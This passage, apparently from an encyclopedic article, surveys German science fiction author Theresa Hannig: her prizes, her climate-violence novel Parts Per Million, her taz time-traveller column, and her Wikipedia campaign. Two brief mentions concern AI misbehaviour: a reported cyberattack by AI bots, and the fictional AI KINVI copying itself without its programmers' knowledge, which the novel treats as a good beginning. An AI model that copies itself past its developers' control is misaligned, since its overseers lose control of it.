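Critics mostly liked the book for its optimism. The science fiction writer Joshua Tree, who gave the speech when it won the Seraph and admitted to being a dystopian himself, said it had opened his eyes. He credited it with "intelligently argued necessity" where one might have expected naivety. The agency uklitag has collected short press extracts, which are naturally friendly but specific enough to be useful. In these, Ruth Petscharnig of the Bavarian broadcaster's BR24 found that the novel makes readers want to change and stays exciting to the end, and Horst Illmer, in the magazine *phantastisch!*, counted it among the most important novels of 2022.

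On Deutschlandfunk Kultur, Lars Schmeink compared *Pantopia* with Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future*, because both are meant to start readers thinking about what can be done. He also called Einbug a god from the machine who gets people to change their minds. Hannig hints at this godlike role many times. Einbug introduces itself in the manner of the Ten Commandments, and its first words as KINVI rework the opening of John's Gospel to say that the word is true and truth is beautiful. Hannig thanks both Schmeink and Jung-Gohlke for reading the manuscript, so neither is a complete outsider. Burdziej takes the religious language as a warning, and compares Pantopia to an attempt to build Augustine's City of God on earth with computers.

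*Pantopia* won the Seraph for best book at the Leipzig Book Fair on 27 April 2023, according to Locus' *2023 SERAPH Winners* (2023). Burdziej reports that it came third in the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, which Aiki Mira's *Neongrau* won (Locus, *2023 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners*, 2023). The fan news site File 770 counts fifty nominated novels, eleven finalists and more than 260 eligible voters in *Kurd Laßwitz Award 2023 Finalists* (2023).

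The jury of the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis was less enthusiastic and put *Pantopia* eighth. Locus' *2023 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2023) lists Nils Westerboer's *Athos 2643* and Andreas Suchanek's *Interspace One* in the first two places. Both also appear in File 770's *SERAPH 2023 Finalists*, so Hannig had beaten them for the SERAPH in the spring. *Neongrau* came only fifth with this jury, which suggests that the experts disagreed about much more than Hannig's novel that year.

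## Later books, the taz column and public campaigns

Fischer Tor published Hannig's next novel after *Pantopia*, *Parts Per Million*, on 25 September 2024 with the subtitle *Gewalt ist eine Option* ("violence is an option"). It is about people who have lost patience with peaceful protest, whereas in *Pantopia* hundreds of millions of people bring down the old order without fighting back. The title is the unit scientists use to measure carbon dioxide in the air, which had risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420 by the time the book came out.

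### A novelist who stops taking notes

The writer Johanna Stromann wants to write a novel about climate activists. In FISCHER Tor's summary, her research becomes dangerous because the state uses violence against the protests. She finds that she can't just document events from the sidelines, and soon the protests don't go far enough for her. When most of the climate groups have been outlawed and their members are in prison, she and the remaining activists start their own group, Parts Per Million, to bring those responsible for the climate catastrophe to justice by any means necessary.

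Some of this resembles real events in Germany, though Hannig's fictional state goes much further. In November 2022, Munich courts sent climate activists who had glued themselves to roads into preventive detention for up to 30 days. The following May, police searched the homes of members of Letzte Generation ("Last Generation"), the best-known of these activist groups, because Munich prosecutors suspected them of forming a criminal organisation.

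The subtitle plays on a stock German phrase, "Gewalt ist keine Lösung" ("violence is no solution"). An option is less than a solution, so the wording leaves Hannig's position somewhat open. The heroine's name may also be a hint. In Bertolt Brecht's play *Die heilige Johanna der Schlachthöfe* ("Saint Joan of the Stockyards"), another Johanna begins as a peaceful mediator in a labour dispute and dies convinced that only violence helps where violence rules. The shared name could be a coincidence, but the two women change in much the same way.

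Johanna Stromann has two reasons for violence, and the plot combines them. One is that the state attacked first and closed off legal protest. The other is that emissions kill people and time is short. The first would justify resistance whatever the protesters wanted, while the second, if valid, would justify violence even in a country where anyone can demonstrate. Since both apply to Johanna, a reader can agree with her and still not know what to think about violence in present-day Germany, where climate groups can march and go to court. The Basic Law recognises only something like the first reason. Article 20 gives Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available, and a warming climate is not an attack on the constitution in that sense.

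Erica Chenoweth, whose research seems to be the basis for the uprising in *Pantopia*, found with Maria Stephan that non-violent campaigns in the twentieth century succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of those campaigns wanted to topple a government or end an occupation, so it isn't clear that the result applies to a movement that wants to move an entire economy off fossil fuels. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm argued in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) that successful movements have often had a militant wing, but he defended destroying property and not attacking people, which the phrase "by any means necessary" does not rule out.

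None of this means Hannig shares Johanna's conclusion. Hannig dedicated *Pantopia* in part to the people who demonstrate for the climate on Fridays, a peaceful form of protest.

Most of the published praise is for the book's force. Andreas Eschbach, one of Germany's best-selling science fiction writers, called it the most intense book he had read in a long time and said anyone who doesn't think about climate change afterwards "is probably dead". In extracts collected by the agency uklitag, Peter Bierl of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (February 2025) found the storytelling too gripping to put down, and Wolfgang Brunner of *Buchwelten* (December 2024) called the novel a must-read. Agencies tend to pick the most favourable lines, and these don't show whether the reviewers found Johanna's case for violence convincing.

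In *phantastisch!* (January 2025), Horst Illmer described *Parts Per Million* as the Central European action version of Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, the book with which Schmeink had compared *Pantopia*. Both comparisons work, because in Robinson's novel central banks pay people to keep carbon in the ground while secret groups sabotage and kill. *Pantopia* more or less covers the economic side and *Parts Per Million* the violent one. Schweitzer Online also recommends *Parts Per Million* to readers of Robinson, Cory Doctorow and Andreas Brandhorst.

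The book does not appear to have matched *Pantopia*'s success with prizes. The uklitag biography highlights *Pantopia*'s Seraph award but mentions no award for the later book.

### A visitor from the next century

Hannig's column in *taz*, a left-wing Berlin daily owned by a cooperative of its readers, is much more cheerful. Its title, *Über Morgen*, means "about tomorrow", but as one word, *übermorgen* means "the day after tomorrow". In the column, Hannig talks to Felix, a time traveller from a hundred years in the future, who explains how people in his time have dealt with whatever is in the news. Felix's home year advances with the calendar, from 2125 last year to 2126 now.

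Older utopias usually send somebody from the present into the future. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a man from Boston falls asleep and wakes up in the year 2000, where his hosts show him round. Hannig instead has the guide, Felix, come to her. This suits a short newspaper column, since Felix only has to answer one question at a time. Felix can also simply report that things turned out well, so Hannig can skip the hardest part, which is explaining how they did. In *Pantopia* she needed several hundred pages to get from the present to the republic, and critics still found flaws in her account.

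In 2025 the small Berlin press Hirnkost published Hannig's *Über Morgen. Geschichten aus einer besseren Zukunft* ("stories from a better future"). The book shares the column's title and hopeful outlook, and presumably grew out of the column. It appears to be her most recent book, and no new novel or prize is known from 2026. The column has continued.

Some of Felix's news is just for fun. In Hannig's *Wettrennen ins All* (2026), on the race into space, the FDP, the German liberal party that lost all its seats in the federal parliament in 2025, builds a base on the moon. Hannig's July column (2026) is about whether people might one day talk only in memes and emojis, and her August column (2026) is about what people in 2126 find beautiful, which is no longer the stomach, legs or bottom. Other columns are closer to ordinary policy. *taz* introduced a December 2024 column on sustainable building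 by describing walls made of hops and insulation made of fungi, and an October 2025 column by describing a "crawling society" in which wheelchairs can stay in the corner because people get about on extra legs.

### AI agents and recorded politicians

Hannig has said little in public about real AI systems, although much of her fiction is about invented ones. Her most recent remark is a joke at the start of *Weltrettung im Jahr 2126* (2026), her column of 30 September on saving the world, where she writes that "we" narrowly averted the end of the world by AI agents the month before. The words link to a *taz* article about a cyberattack by OpenAI bots in July, with a headline saying that this ought to worry us.

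Hannig notices that she is getting tenser and that her friends talk more and more about worst cases, emigrating or stocking up for a disaster. Felix's answer is the World Destruction Games, in which the world's best players compete to ruin a simulated earth as effectively as possible. The simulation runs on a quantum computer, and humanity learns from watching it to give up its self-destructive habits.

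This idea has some merit. Companies already pay hackers to break into their systems to find the weak spots first, and armies play war games for the same reason. But these exercises help people who want to avoid a disaster and don't know how it might happen. People have known for decades how climate disaster might happen, and it is hard to see what another demonstration would add. The games would do more good against dangers nobody has thought of yet, and AI agents are a fair example.

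One joke doesn't show that Hannig has changed her mind, but her subject has changed. In her 2020 interview with Schmeink, she worried about surveillance and machines that can suffer, which both concern what people do with or to a machine. A bot that carries out a cyberattack is a different problem, closer to KINVI copying itself without its programmers' knowledge in *Pantopia*. That scene is the beginning of a better world in the novel, but in the column Hannig presents the real cyberattack as a reason to be nervous.

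Hannig had always rejected surveillance, but her column of 14 April 2024 seems at first to reverse her position on data protection. *taz* explained in its introduction that people in the future will monitor politicians at all times because politicians talk nonsense or claim that they can't remember.

Perhaps she was only teasing. But one can reasonably hold both views by arguing that people with power owe the public more openness than the public owes them. The republic in *Pantopia* already opens all its administrative records to every member. Recording politicians around the clock goes much further, because it also records everyone who talks to them, including constituents with private troubles and officials who want to report a crime. These people would have the same complaint that Hannig made in 2017 about a stranger recording her for later use.

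### More votes for the young, and a trial run for everyone

Hannig's column of 27 October 2026 starts with television pictures of riots in France, which had begun as peaceful demonstrations by school pupils and students for better education and social justice. In her *Mitbestimmung und Alter* (2026), about age and having a say, younger voters in 2126 have more votes than older ones, and an eighteen-year-old has 83.

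If voters lose one vote each year, a sixty-year-old has 41 votes and a hundred-year-old still has one, so a voter's age and number of votes add up to 101. Philosophers have discussed milder versions of this idea. For example, William MacAskill suggested in 2019 that countries might give younger voters more weight because they will live with the results for longer.

The obvious objection is that votes should be equal, and the Basic Law requires equal elections. A defender can reply that the scheme is equal over a lifetime, since everyone gets the same number of votes at eighteen and loses them at the same rate. That reply has some merit, but it fails for people who become citizens late. Someone who moves to Germany and takes citizenship at fifty would never have had the larger number of votes that younger citizens get. The scheme would also do nothing about the non-voters who bothered Hannig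 in 2017, unless having 83 votes made a young person more likely to vote.

Hannig's column *Berufswahl in der Zukunft* (6 December 2026), on choosing a job in the future, connects work and defence. It begins with a ceremony at which recruits of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, took their pledge. Hannig attended as a city councillor, presumably for Fürstenfeldbruck, where she lives. She found the ceremony impressive, but felt queasy when a whole company roared "Für Deutschland!" ("for Germany").

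Hannig writes that she grew up while the Bundeswehr was steadily losing importance and defence seemed out of date. She would like to live in that pacifist Germany again, but says that attackers, unfortunately, decide whether a country has to defend itself. She calls herself too realistic to expect world peace even in 2126.

This is the clearest shift in her public views. In *Pantopia*, which appeared in early 2022, around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, armies disappear along with states. Nearly five years later, Hannig still prefers a world without armies but no longer has her time traveller deliver one. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because Pantopia covers the whole earth and has nobody left to attack it, while the column is about a single country with neighbours.

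In Felix's century, a two-year phase in which people get to know different kinds of work has solved the recruitment problem for both the army and the skilled trades. Felix tried the Bundeswehr and was free to leave. Hannig hopes that the arrangement would also get people out of their bubbles. Unlike the agency in *Die Optimierer*, it lets people find the right job by trying and judge for themselves whether it fits. This is slower, and two years is a long time, but nobody would tell someone like Martina Fischer that she isn't needed.

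### Women in the genre and in Wikipedia

Hannig's best-known campaign was for more visibility for women and non-binary people on German Wikipedia. In 2019 she started a list there of women who write science fiction in German, and when another editor soon proposed deleting it, she responded with a petition.

German has separate words for a male and a female author, *Autor* and *Autorin*, but German Wikipedia still files everyone under the masculine form and records sex in a separate category. Defenders of the practice say that the masculine form includes everybody and that an encyclopedia should not divide a profession by sex. Their position is consistent, but it leaves readers without a page that shows the women in a genre. A list would have provided one without changing the rule for anybody else, so the objection to a list seems weaker than the objection to splitting every category in two.

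However, a list can only include published authors, so the imbalance starts earlier, with publishers. German Wikipedia normally accepts a novelist after two books with a regular publisher. If the big science fiction publishers take on few women, few women qualify, and editors will reproduce the imbalance even when they apply the rule fairly. The October 2019 row over the women missing from the lists of the publishers behind the "Think Ursula!" panel is therefore part of the same campaign. One of those publishers, Tor, published *Pantopia* a little over two years later.

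Hannig also campaigned under the hashtag #fantastischeFrauen, in which *fantastisch* means both "wonderful" and "belonging to Phantastik". Author Wars, a bibliography website, lists an essay by Hannig titled "Mehr Diversität! Mehr Realität wagen!" ("More diversity! Dare more reality!"). The second half echoes Willy Brandt's promise as the new chancellor in 1969 to "dare more democracy". In the title, Hannig treats a cast without diversity as unrealistic, whereas people who dislike diverse casts in fiction tend to call them forced.

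### Talks, foresight and a local prize

Hannig gives talks on science fiction and digital technology, many of them prompted by *Pantopia*. Before that novel was published, she introduced it as her current project at a filmed *Fireside Chat*, where she also read from *Die Unvollkommenen* and took questions from the audience. In 2024 she took part in Innovation Alliance, a foresight project. Foresight means working out several possible futures so that an organisation can prepare for more than one. Novelists are useful for it because they are used to asking how a new technology would change everyday life.

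In 2023 Hannig received the Tassilo, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s culture prize for the region around Munich. The paper's Fürstenfeldbruck pages had been covering her readings since at least 2019. She still criticized the *Süddeutsche* when it planned to cut back its local reporting in the autumn of 2024. Her time traveller called the decision fatal for democracy and reported that people still need local journalism a hundred years from now.
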